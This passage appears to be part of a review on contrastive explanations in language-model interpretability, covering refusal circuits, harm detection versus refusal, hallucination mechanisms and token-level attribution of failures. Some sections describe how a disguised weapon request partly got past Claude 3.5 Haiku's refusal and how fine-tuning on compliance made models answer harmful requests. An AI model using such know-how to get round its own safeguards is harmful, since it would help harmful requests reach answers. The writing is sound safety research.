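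Using whole replies removes the need to guess how a refusal will begin, but it makes the foil one particular refusal, whose wording can distort the result. A refusal to help plant a bomb is likely to mention bombs, so a head that merely carried the topic of bombs into the flower run could raise the refusal's probability without playing any part in the decision to refuse. For the dose, the investigator would do better to compare two requests about children's medicines, one that the assistant answered and one that it refused.

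The team tested the method on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 prompt pairs per task. After ranking the heads, they *steered* the model by changing the outputs of the top-ranked ones. A second language model judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour and was still relevant and fluent.

The team compared their ranking with a random choice of heads and with a ranking by *linear probes*. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of example using one head's output. It can detect information in the head that has no effect on the reply. The table gives the average success rate at producing refusals, over 120 combinations of how many heads the team changed and how strongly. Difference-in-means steering adds the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to a head's output. Mean steering replaces the output with the average for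 the contrasting prompts, and ReFT learns an adjustment from examples.

| Model | Steering method | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-14B | Mean steering | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-14B | ReFT | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-13B | Difference-in-means | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-13B | Mean steering | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
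| OLMo-13B | ReFT | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Mean steering | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | ReFT | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Probes did better than patching twice on OLMo, and in one of those cases random heads also did slightly better than patching. Probes also did better in some of the other comparisons that used mean steering, such as reducing sycophancy on SOLAR (0.61 against 0.46) and making Qwen write in verse (0.45 against 0.20). Across all three tasks, patching averaged 0.40, probes 0.34 and random choice 0.27. A version that switched heads off, without using the contrasting prompt, averaged 0.26, so the contrasting prompt seems to supply much of the useful information.

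Successful steering is weak evidence about why a model behaved as it did. On the haiku prompts, changing a random 3 per cent of the heads could reduce sycophancy every time, but that is no reason to think those heads had caused it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues were looking for good places to intervene, which need not be where the fault originated.

### The circuit depends on the two endpoints

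Circuit studies of steering face the same difficulty. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran models with and without refusal steering on the same text. At each position in the reply where the two runs favoured different tokens, they took the logit difference between those tokens. About a tenth of the connections they examined accounted for 85 per cent of the effect of steering, but the same connections may not explain a refusal in an unsteered model.

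In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied that question in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split the model's computation at a chosen direction. A *reconstruction circuit* is the set of earlier connections that supply the value along that direction, and a *transmission circuit* is the set of later connections that carry a change in that value through to the reply.

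For refusal, both circuits were small. Only 699 of 260,956 earlier connections, or 0.27 per cent, recovered 98.8 per cent of the value along the refusal direction. In another test, the researchers disabled the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, and the mean refusal log-odds on harmful prompts fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Disabling random sets of connections made little difference. With the 3,000 connections still disabled, restoring only the value along the refusal direction brought the log-odds back to 4.1. For this measure, at least, nearly all of the circuit's influence went through that one value at each position in the prompt.

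The result for sycophancy was quite different and depended on what the researchers compared. The next table shows how much of the difference between two runs each circuit recovered.

| Runs compared | Connections in the circuit | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| With and without steering | 2,998 | 91.6% |
| Instruction to be sycophantic and instruction not to be | 9,776 | 16.9% |
| Instruction to be sycophantic and instruction not to be | 99,979 | 76.8% |

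The first circuit includes only later layers, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but a circuit that carried nearly all the effect of steering was much smaller than one that carried most of the effect of an ordinary instruction. Replacing only the value along the sycophancy direction removed about 30 per cent of the preference for flattering answers that the instruction had created, whereas replacing all of the model's internal values at that layer removed 81 per cent.

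Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that a circuit depends on its endpoints, the two runs that the investigator compares, so they report the comparison alongside every circuit. The warning also applies to their refusal result, where the second endpoint was the same harmful prompt with the refusal direction deleted, rather than a request that the model had answered. The 699 connections therefore show what restores the signal after that deletion, but not why a particular harmful request failed to produce it.

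### Recognising harm and refusing

A model may answer a harmful request because it does not detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. The logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure" can be equally low in both cases, so a low value alone does not show which one occurred.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the difference in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded internal values at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template after it. They first averaged these values separately for harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, in which it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because these cases distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

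At the end of the request, the values for harmful requests that the model had answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and the values for harmless requests that it had refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the values instead grouped requests by whether the model refused them. The unexpected effect in the early Llama 2 experiment was also at a template token. The researchers who ran it suspected that they had altered a representation of harm, but the later result suggests that they may have altered something closer to the decision to refuse.

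Zhao and colleagues then subtracted averages to obtain a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. To distinguish their effects, the team asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

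To measure how often a model internally represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway, the team built a detector. It labels a request harmful if the model's internal values at the request's last token are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. Among harmful requests that the models had answered, it flagged 93.9 per cent on Llama 2, 59.3 per cent on Llama 3 and 54.6 per cent on Qwen2. When Llama 2 failed, therefore, it had nearly always represented the request as harmful but had not gone on to refuse. On the other two models, the detector labelled over 40 per cent of the answered requests harmless, which suggests that the model had not represented them as harmful. The exact percentages depend on the cut-off between the two averages, which is somewhat arbitrary.

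The distinction also helps when comparing two versions of a model. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. It would therefore be wrong to say that the retrained version answers where the old one refused because it has lost the ability to recognise harm.

Later studies mostly support the separation between detecting harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm in its middle layers and produced the refusal in its late layers, along nearly perpendicular directions. This helps explain how the model could detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse unevenly across them. *HARC* (2026) found a similar structure in five model families. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in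 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmfulness remains readable inside a model when a request goes through a tool call, even though refusal changes.

The separation has limits. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusal depended specifically on harm in only two of four models, and only one of those two results came from a causal test. A third model responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because harm mattered far more than alarming wording in a test that varied the two independently.

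Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate causes, because one signal can still trigger a different one, as a smoke detector's sensor sets off its siren. Better evidence comes from the cases in which one signal is present without the other, and from the experiment that made the two directions produce opposite answers.

In the dose example, the safety team could check whether the parent's request produced a harmfulness signal. If it did not, the model may need training examples that present children's doses as risky. If the signal was strong, more examples of risky requests might not help much, and the team should find out why the signal did not lead to a refusal.

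### One reply, several explanations

A single reply can involve both kinds of failure at different points. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a user disguised a request for instructions on making a weapon. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, named the weapon, gave some general information about making it, and then declined to go into detail.

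The researchers traced individual tokens of the reply with *attribution graphs*, which approximate the model's computation as a network of *features* and show which features contributed to a chosen token. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable concept. For comparison, the team first traced a direct request for the same instructions, which the model refused. Features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. Those in turn activated features for harmful requests, which led to the refusal.

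The model named the weapon rather than refusing because it failed to register the harm. As the model handled the disguised request, separate processes each contributed part of the weapon's name, and the parts came together only in the output. Until the model had written the word, it had no internal representation of the weapon, so nothing could trigger a refusal.

**Why did the model carry on after naming the weapon?** By then the word was in the text, and features for the weapon were active. The attribution graphs for the next few words showed mainly copying and ordinary grammar. They could not show why no refusal began, because they leave out inactive features. Lipton's difference condition suggests looking for something that was present when the model did refuse. Features for making the weapon were active in the direct request but not yet here. The model had represented the weapon and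 the request for instructions but had not connected them.

The researchers tested this by switching on one of the missing features just after the model had named the weapon. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse at once. Switching on features for the weapon in general never made refusal the most likely outcome, and raised its probability from almost nothing to 6 per cent at most. The comparison with the direct request had therefore identified a cause that could not appear in the graph of the harmful reply.

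**Why did the model continue after making the connection?** After a few more words, the features for making the weapon reached about 80 per cent of their level in the direct request. The model had now detected the harm, but the probability of an immediate refusal was still only about 5 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to a competing tendency to finish a sentence it has already begun. More training on recognising weapons would not obviously help at this point.

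**Why did it stop when it did?** At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for new sentences to favour the word "However", which introduced the refusal. One group of refusal features worked against "However" and favoured "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals. An investigator who treated "I" as the only sign of refusal would have misread "However" as evidence against refusal. This part of the explanation is also incomplete, because the graphs did not trace attention. Blocking the new-sentence features had different effects depending on whether the model's attention could adjust, so an important part of the mechanism lay in attention.

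A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how a comparison case can mislead. The model had refused another disguised request for the same instructions. The researchers expected this request to fall midway between the direct request and the disguised one that had partly succeeded, which would have made it an ideal comparison. But the features for making the weapon, which had driven the refusal of the direct request, seemed to play no part in this refusal.

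The researchers then changed the request to a harmless one about how to detect the weapon. The model still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked how to make one. A graph for that part of the reply suggested that the pressure to finish a sentence can keep a refusal going as well as an answer. The researchers could not find the root cause of the refusal because it traced back to parts of the computation that their method could not interpret. If they had used this refusal as their comparison without tracing it, they might have explained the harmful reply by the absence of something that also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

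## Explaining a wrong answer rather than a correct one or none

If the company is willing to let its assistant give doses, the relevant foils are the correct answer (5 mg) and an abstention. People usually call a confident false answer a *hallucination*. Explaining why a model hallucinated instead of abstaining takes different evidence from explaining why it did not give the correct answer. In a case from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence explains only why the model did not abstain.

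### Why the model answered instead of abstaining

Training on ordinary text rewards a model for guessing. When Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The model had no information about Batkin, but such sentences nearly always end with the name of a sport. In the chat format, where later training had made such guesses less likely, it produced an apology for finding no record of a sports figure with that name.

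An attribution graph for the first word of the apology showed two competing groups of features. Features for sport favoured naming a sport, while a stronger group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", favoured the apology. Features that respond to all kinds of chat prompts activate the "can't answer" group directly, so the model seems to abstain by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect and also seem to switch on by default whenever a name appears.

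The model answers only when something suppresses that default. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model replied "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features for Jordan had activated features for familiar people and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. Switching on the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

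Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using *sparse autoencoders*, programs that separate a model's internal values into more interpretable directions. Some directions indicated whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Changing the values along these directions could make a model decline questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it didn't.

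Lindsey and colleagues then looked at an error that arose without any interference. They asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model abstained.

This is what Miller calls a bi-factual comparison, and it suits the foil of abstaining. None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan. Suppressing them in the Karpathy prompt strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model abstain, while switching them on in the Batson prompt made it invent an answer. The features therefore meet Lipton's difference condition, and the experiments support the claim that they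 helped cause the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, describes the error as a "misfire" in which a familiar name suppresses the default of abstaining even though the model lacks the answer.

The mechanism is probably incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their natural activity to get interesting effects. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt also failed to make the model abstain, which the simple account would not predict. This error also comes from the cases where the method worked, and attribution graphs gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case shows that misplaced recognition can cause a hallucination, but not how often it does.

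### Why it named that paper

Lindsey and colleagues say only that the title was a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is well known in that field. They report no experiment on the choice of title. Their suggestion may well be right, but it doesn't explain why the model named this paper rather than one Karpathy wrote, because his own papers are also about deep learning.

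The model may have given the wrong paper rather than a correct one because the wrong paper is more famous. To test this, an investigator would need to use a correct title as the foil and compare the two titles where they diverge, which may not be at the first word. Karpathy is a co-author of "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", so a correct answer could also have begun with "ImageNet", and the first wrong word would then be "Classification".

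The experiments on known-answer features can't show why the model gave a wrong title rather than the correct one, because suppressing those features made the model decline to answer. A developer who weakened them would reduce false citations without increasing correct ones.

Models can give wrong answers even when they have the relevant facts, so the model may have known some of Karpathy's papers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. They asked the model to choose the scientist who matched the whole description, without searching the web, and asked about the relevant facts separately.

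The study tested eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions. When the only options were the two names, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time. In many of those cases the model answered the separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge could not explain why it chose the wrong name over the right one.

Hu and colleagues think the model follows an association that was common in its training data and gives too little weight to the decisive fact. They write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $z$ as

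$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\,P(y \mid z; k,t)$$

where $k$ is a cue in the prompt, such as a scientist's name, and $t$ is the task that the model associates with it. If a misleading pair of cue and task was more common in training, it gets more weight and can determine the answer.

However, the derivation assumes that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative odds. Since the decisive fact is part of the prompt, this amounts to assuming that the model ignores it. The formula describes what such an error would look like, but it doesn't explain why the best set-up used the fact correctly more than 97 per cent of the time and ignored it the rest of the time.

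The company could run the same kind of check on the child's dose by asking the assistant for it in a fresh conversation. If the assistant answers 5 mg, the company should look for what in the parent's conversation kept it from giving that answer. If it answers 50 mg again or makes up another figure, the better question may be why it gave a dose at all.

### Finding the first wrong token and its foil

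In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why models preferred wrong tokens to better ones in hundreds of failures. They took the failures from four *benchmarks*, standard collections of test problems, because most earlier studies of models' internals had used short prompts written for the purpose. The failures on three of the benchmarks came from the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and those on GAIA2 came from a version with 4 billion. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards. They always chose the most probable token, so that other researchers could reproduce each failure.

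The team first looked for the earliest token at which the output went wrong. In GAIA2, where a model carries out tasks with software tools, that could be the first token of the wrong tool's name. Four larger language models each proposed a token, and if at least two agreed, human annotators checked the result.

On three benchmarks, at least two of the larger models chose the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 per cent. Tan and colleagues treat the higher figures as evidence that the procedure is reliable, but choosing a nearby token can change the question. In "Give 50 mg", an investigator who marked "mg" instead of "50" would be asking why the model chose that unit, not why it chose that number. The agreement tables also leave out GAIA2, which has by far the longest prompts.

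To choose the foil, the team looked at the ten tokens the model had ranked highest at the point of the error. They took the highest-ranked one that would lead to a more correct continuation. If none would, they looked at the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model.

They also imposed a *recovery criterion*, which requires that replacing the wrong token with the foil bring the output back to a correct course. This lets one token stand for a correct answer. In the dose example, "5" would meet the criterion if the model then wrote "mg" and completed a sound reply, but not if it wrote "tablets". Tan and colleagues think they could relax the criterion, partly because other plausible foils mostly gave similar results in a small check.

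An appendix describes a looser procedure. Annotators could work out a foil by hand if neither model supplied one, and a foil only had to "plausibly" lead to a better continuation. It is therefore unclear how many foils passed a test run.

Finally, the wrong token's logit had to exceed the foil's by more than 1. Running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift a logit difference by up to about 0.5, so a smaller gap might reflect rounding. The next table shows what happened to the failures.

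| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tested | Following instructions | Using software tools | Mathematics | Writing code |
| Average prompt length, in tokens | 54 | 12,374 | 116 | 169 |
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Failures with a usable pair of tokens | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |
| Excluded: output never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Excluded: no clear first wrong token | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
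| Excluded: no valid foil | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Excluded: logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The lack of a valid foil excluded the most cases on every benchmark except EvalPlus, where more were excluded for having no clear first wrong token. The percentages add up to 107 for IFEval and 105 for MATH, so the usable rates and the exclusions cannot describe exactly the same set of failures.

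### Tracing the preference back to the prompt

Once they had a pair of tokens, Tan and colleagues divided the logit difference among the words of the prompt with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. The method starts with the logit difference at the output and works backwards through the model. If $R_j$ is the share of the difference that belongs to an internal value $j$, the method splits it among the values $i$ in the layer before that fed into it, then adds up what each of those receives:

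$$R_j = \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Suppose a value has a relevance of 2 and the rules trace three-quarters of it to the word "packet". That word receives 1.5 from this value, plus any relevance it receives from other values.

In practice the calculation resembles gradient × input, with modified rules for passing gradients through each part of the model. As before, positive scores favour the wrong token and negative scores favour the foil. The team's version doesn't guarantee that the scores sum exactly to the logit difference.

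The team displayed the scores as a heatmap over the prompt. When the heatmap wasn't informative, they drew a graph of how relevance moved between tokens from layer to layer. They then sorted each case by whether the heatmap showed the problem, only the graph did, or neither did. The heatmap was enough in most cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the twentieth power was about 1.4 and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1, the kind of error that no word in the prompt explains.

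In the most common pattern, which Tan and colleagues call underweighting, a relevant word contributed too little. In one IFEval case, the user wanted a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, written without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score. It clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the smaller one.

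A heatmap shows what a word contributed, but judging that it contributed "too little" depends on what it should have contributed. The larger model provides a comparison case in which the instruction had the right effect. But "underweighting" may be the wrong name for the fault. An appendix on what appears to be the same case reports that the method gave relatively high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". Both findings could be true if those words made a comma *more* likely. The small model would then have been responding to the ban in the wrong direction rather than neglecting it.

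The opposite pattern, overweighting, appeared in a coding task. The model had to write a function that lists the even digits between two numbers, $a$ and $b$, regardless of which is larger. It started the loop at $a$ instead of the smaller number, apparently because it gave too much weight to the $a$ in the function's first line.

In another case, the user asked for names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" where it should have opened a pair of brackets. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for the brackets, which made "First" about 190 times as probable. The heatmap showed strong scores for both tokens and gave little indication of why the model wrote "First" instead, so explaining this case required the graph.

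In the graph, the evidence for the brackets overtook the evidence for "First" at layer 16. But "First" then received large additions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets received only two, at layers 22 and 24. Tan and colleagues explain no further. In the prompt, the sentence after the request begins with "First", so the model had probably just continued copying. The graph shows where the preference grew, but interpreting that growth requires knowledge of the task.

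### How much the annotators and the masking test add

The categories depend on people's judgement, and at first the annotators often disagreed. This table shows how often two annotators gave the same case the same label before and after they discussed the definitions, with the number of cases in brackets.

| | Did the heatmap or graph explain the failure? | Which pattern was it? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, before | 71.4% (21) | 38.9% (18) |
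| MATH, before | 50.0% (16) | 40.0% (5) |
| EvalPlus, before | 47.4% (19) | 58.3% (12) |
| EvalPlus, after | 88.2% (34) | 83.3% (24) |

Initial agreement on patterns was very low. In a related check on IFEval, 70 per cent of the labels were underweighting, 5 per cent overweighting and 25 per cent both. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree over half the time. Discussion raised agreement a great deal, but the team measured it again only on EvalPlus and gives no figures for GAIA2. Higher agreement also shows only that people can learn to read a heatmap in the same way, and they could still be wrong about the cause.

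The masking test comes closer to testing causes. For 60 random cases from all four benchmarks, the team hid the highest-scoring prompt tokens one after another until the model's most probable token was no longer the wrong one. Their method always worked and needed 1.7 tokens on average. A similar method needed 2.0 tokens, and ordinary gradients needed 3.7 and failed in 3.3 per cent of cases.

Tan and colleagues count a "fix" whenever the model stops preferring the wrong token, even if it doesn't choose the foil. If hiding the word "medicine" in the parent's request made the assistant write "Sorry" or "500" instead of "50", the test would still count that as a success. The scores are evidently better than gradients at finding words that influence the wrong token, but the test doesn't show that those words decided between that token and the foil. The team also didn't try hiding random words,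 so it is unclear how easily these predictions change when any part of a short prompt is hidden.

### Which failures the method leaves out

The rates in the main table imply about 55 usable cases from IFEval, 51 from GAIA2, 37 from MATH and 53 from EvalPlus, or 196 out of 926 failures. But Tan and colleagues say that an appendix covers all 57 usable cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, when the rates imply about 145 for those three. The appendix may describe only a first batch, because it includes 19 EvalPlus cases, the same number the annotators labelled before their discussion. They labelled another 34 after it, which makes 53. Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is hard to know how many cases their percentages are based on.

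In the first round of labelling, annotators assigned a pattern to 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases. If those shares are typical of the usable cases, the method found a recognisable pattern in roughly 18 per cent of all failures on IFEval, 12 per cent on EvalPlus and 13 per cent on MATH.

The excluded failures probably differ from the included ones. A usable case needs a wrong token that people can identify and a foil that leads to a correct answer. Often the foil must also be among the model's ten highest-ranked options. These requirements select for errors in which the model was close to succeeding, because replacing one token usually wouldn't fix the answer if the model lacked the knowledge to get it right. Underweighting may therefore be common among near misses without being the most common cause of failure in general.

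For some excluded cases, a different foil might be better than a looser recovery criterion. When no available token leads to a correct answer, the investigator can ask why the model didn't abstain. That question still has a clear foil, such as the start of an apology, and the known-answer features helped answer it for Karpathy. Most benchmarks would count an abstention as a failure, but a parent would much prefer it to a wrong dose.

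The small models and simplified settings also limit the results. On every benchmark except GAIA2, the team turned off the model's extended reasoning before it answers. When they turned it back on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same labels, four had a different pair of tokens, and one had output that never ended. Most IFEval errors are breaches of a simple instruction, so the test provides little evidence about errors that begin in a long chain of reasoning.

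Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the 0.6-billion-parameter model's IFEval failures. The larger models usually preferred the foil, and the words of the instruction favoured it, as they had not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The team concludes that larger models improve for the right reasons.

Two things weaken that conclusion. The smallest model had got all of these cases wrong, so almost any other model would do better on them. The scores also divide up the logit difference, so they should become more negative overall whenever the preference moves towards the foil. The useful finding is the change in the instruction's own score, because the improvement could have come entirely from other parts of the prompt.

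The graphs did not provide a list of failure types either. In the 23 cases that heatmaps had not explained, grouping the graphs by how relevance built up across the layers gave quite different results from grouping them by where the relevance came from, so an investigator still has to read each graph individually.

### Errors without a single first token

Code had the highest share of failures with no clear first wrong token, at 43.3 per cent. One likely reason is that a programmer can often repair a faulty program in several places. If a function fails on negative numbers, the programmer could reject them at the start, convert them in the middle or handle them at the end. The location of the first wrong token depends on which repair is used for comparison.

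An omission may have no wrong token. Suppose everything in the assistant's reply is true, including the dose, but it doesn't mention that the child must not have more than four doses a day. An investigator could treat the end of the reply as the error and the start of a warning as the foil, but the warning could have gone almost anywhere in the reply.

Even when the error seems obvious, its position depends on the foil. The reply about Karpathy began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is". If the model should have abstained, it went wrong at "One", because its abstentions begin with "I". If it should have named a correct paper, it went wrong only at the title. Tan and colleagues locate the error first and then choose the foil. That order works when a benchmark already defines the correct answer, but after an incident the company has to decide which outcome it wanted before it can look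 for the first wrong token.

Errors can also build up over several sentences. The assistant might write that the packet is the standard strength, then that the standard dose applies, and then "50 mg". Attribution at "50" would point mainly to the assistant's previous sentence, and attribution for that sentence would point to the one before it. Choosing the earliest departure is meant to prevent this, but the first sentence may be true and mislead only when combined with the second.

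Tan and colleagues suggest extending the method from tokens to phrases or steps of reasoning. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared whole replies for refusals, which removes the need to find the first error, but the wording of the chosen reply can still distort the result.

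## When a different foil gives a different cause

Suppose an investigator has found why the assistant answered 50 mg rather than 5 mg and wants to know how much the diagnosis depends on the comparison. The investigator could replace the foil "5" with another of the same kind, such as "five", which would also begin a correct answer, or with one of a different kind, such as the start of a refusal. The investigator could also keep both tokens and change the comparison prompt, the second request that activation patching compares with the parent's. Researchers may call any of these a change of contrast, but each should affect the diagnosis differently.

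### Which contributions should change

Suppose a component adds $a_c$ to the logit of the fact, $b_c$ to the logit of the original foil and $b'_c$ to the logit of the new one. It contributes $a_c - b_c$ to the original logit difference and $a_c - b'_c$ to the new one. The change in its contribution is

$$(a_c - b'_c) - (a_c - b_c) = b_c - b'_c$$

The fact has dropped out. A component's contribution changes only if the component treats the two foils differently, however strongly it favours the fact.

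In the dose example, readiness to answer cancels out when the foil is "5" but not when it is "I", because "5" and "50" are both answers, while "I" begins a refusal. The adult-dose association adds nothing to either foil, so its contribution stays the same. Diagnoses should therefore differ most when one foil shares something important with the fact and the other doesn't.

Even two correct foils can give different causes. Suppose another component makes the model write doses in digits by lowering the logit of "five" by 6, and "five" otherwise gets the same contributions as "5". The logit difference between "50" and "five" is then 7.5, and 6 of that comes from the preference for digits. An investigator who chose "five" as the foil would conclude that number formatting was the main cause of the overdose.

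The profession classifier that Jacovi and colleagues studied is a similar case in a real model. Hiding names and pronouns mattered when the foil for "paralegal" was "attorney", but hardly at all when it was "composer". All three are professions, but paralegals' and attorneys' biographies are both about law, so the classifier probably relied more on gender cues to choose between them. Whether two foils give the same cause depends on what each shares with the fact, even when they belong to the same category.

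A new comparison prompt makes different contributions cancel. Let $u$ be the direction that separates the two tokens, $x$ the parent's request and $x'$ the comparison request. If a component's output is $h_c$, patching measures a direct effect of roughly

$$u \cdot \big(h_c(x) - h_c(x')\big)$$

Patching misses a component that favours "50" over "5" equally in both requests. For example, if the comparison request left out the strength printed on the packet, the copied number's contribution would fall from 1 to 0, but the adult-dose association would contribute 2 in both runs. Patching would then find the copying and miss the association. If the comparison request instead kept the strength and replaced the brand name with the generic one, patching could find the association and miss the copying, even though the fact and the foil would be the same in both experiments.

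### How much survives a change of foil

Tan and colleagues ran a small test of how changing the foil affected their diagnoses. They made three more pairs of tokens for each of 12 randomly chosen failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens that contributed most to the model's preference for the wrong token stayed in the top ten. The researchers concluded that their diagnoses were stable across plausible alternatives.

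This is much more overlap than chance would produce. The average IFEval prompt has 54 tokens, and two random sets of ten tokens from it would share about two. Even if only half the tokens had positive scores, the expected overlap would be less than four.

However, the foils were probably all of one kind. Tan and colleagues do not list them, but they ran the check to see whether they could accept foils that a weak model could not turn into a correct answer. They were still aiming for a better answer, and nothing suggests that any of the foils began a refusal or an abstention. The result is therefore evidence that a diagnosis stays the same when the foil "5" is replaced by another that leads to the right dose. Yin and Neubig's finding that similar foils tend to have similar explanations also supports this. Neither result shows that a diagnosis would stay the same if the foil changed from "5"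 to "I can't help with that".

Some of the overlap also comes from how the scores are calculated. Because the method works much like gradient × input, a token's score is its support for the fact minus its support for the foil. Changing the foil doesn't change the first term, so a token that strongly supports the wrong answer will tend to stay near the top whatever the foil, as it would in an ordinary attribution with no foil.

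The check also covered only the ten tokens with the highest positive scores. A new foil might have more effect on the negative scores, which matter for the team's most common diagnosis, that the model had underweighted a word such as "commas". The check therefore can't show whether that diagnosis still held with the new foil.

A high overlap between two lists of causes can hide a change in the main cause. In the dose example, only the adult-dose association and the copied number have positive contributions when the foil is "5". Both still have positive contributions when the foil is "I", but the largest contribution now comes from readiness to answer, which was not on the first list. Similarly, the two or three tokens that were new to a typical top ten in the study could have included the most important one.

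### Four comparisons in a protein model

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. A protein language model predicts missing letters from the rest of the string. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how such models handle proteins that contain two exact or approximate copies of a segment. They hid one letter in one copy, and the model could recover it from the other.

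To find the components responsible, they compared each protein with a version in which they had damaged the other copy. They did this in four ways with a model called ESM-3:

- They replaced every letter in the copy with the substitute most similar to it, according to a standard table based on evolution.
- They replaced half the letters with the least similar substitutes.
- They shuffled the letters.
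- They blanked the letters out.

All four harmed the model's predictions about equally. For each, the team ranked attention heads and MLP layers and kept just enough to preserve 85 per cent of the model's performance, measured against the damaged version.

The similar substitutes gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other comparisons contained most of the same components. Circuits from one comparison remained about as faithful when the team tested them with another. Of the individual neurons found with similar substitutes, 83.29 per cent were also found with shuffling. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of comparison affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

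The result for neurons was slightly less reassuring, since only 73.5 per cent of those that matched a biological concept, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids, turned up again. One would expect these neurons in particular to depend on the comparison, because a similar substitute preserves much of a letter's chemistry and shuffling does not. Sampling noise may explain part of the loss. When the team repeated the original search on five random samples of proteins, 9,461 neurons appeared at least once, but only 3,394 appeared in at least four searches.

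All four comparisons also test nearly the same thing, because each one removes the repeated segment. The study gives good evidence that the method of removal matters little, but it did not compare removing the repeat with removing something else. It also did not vary the foil, because its measure was the log-probability of the correct letter.

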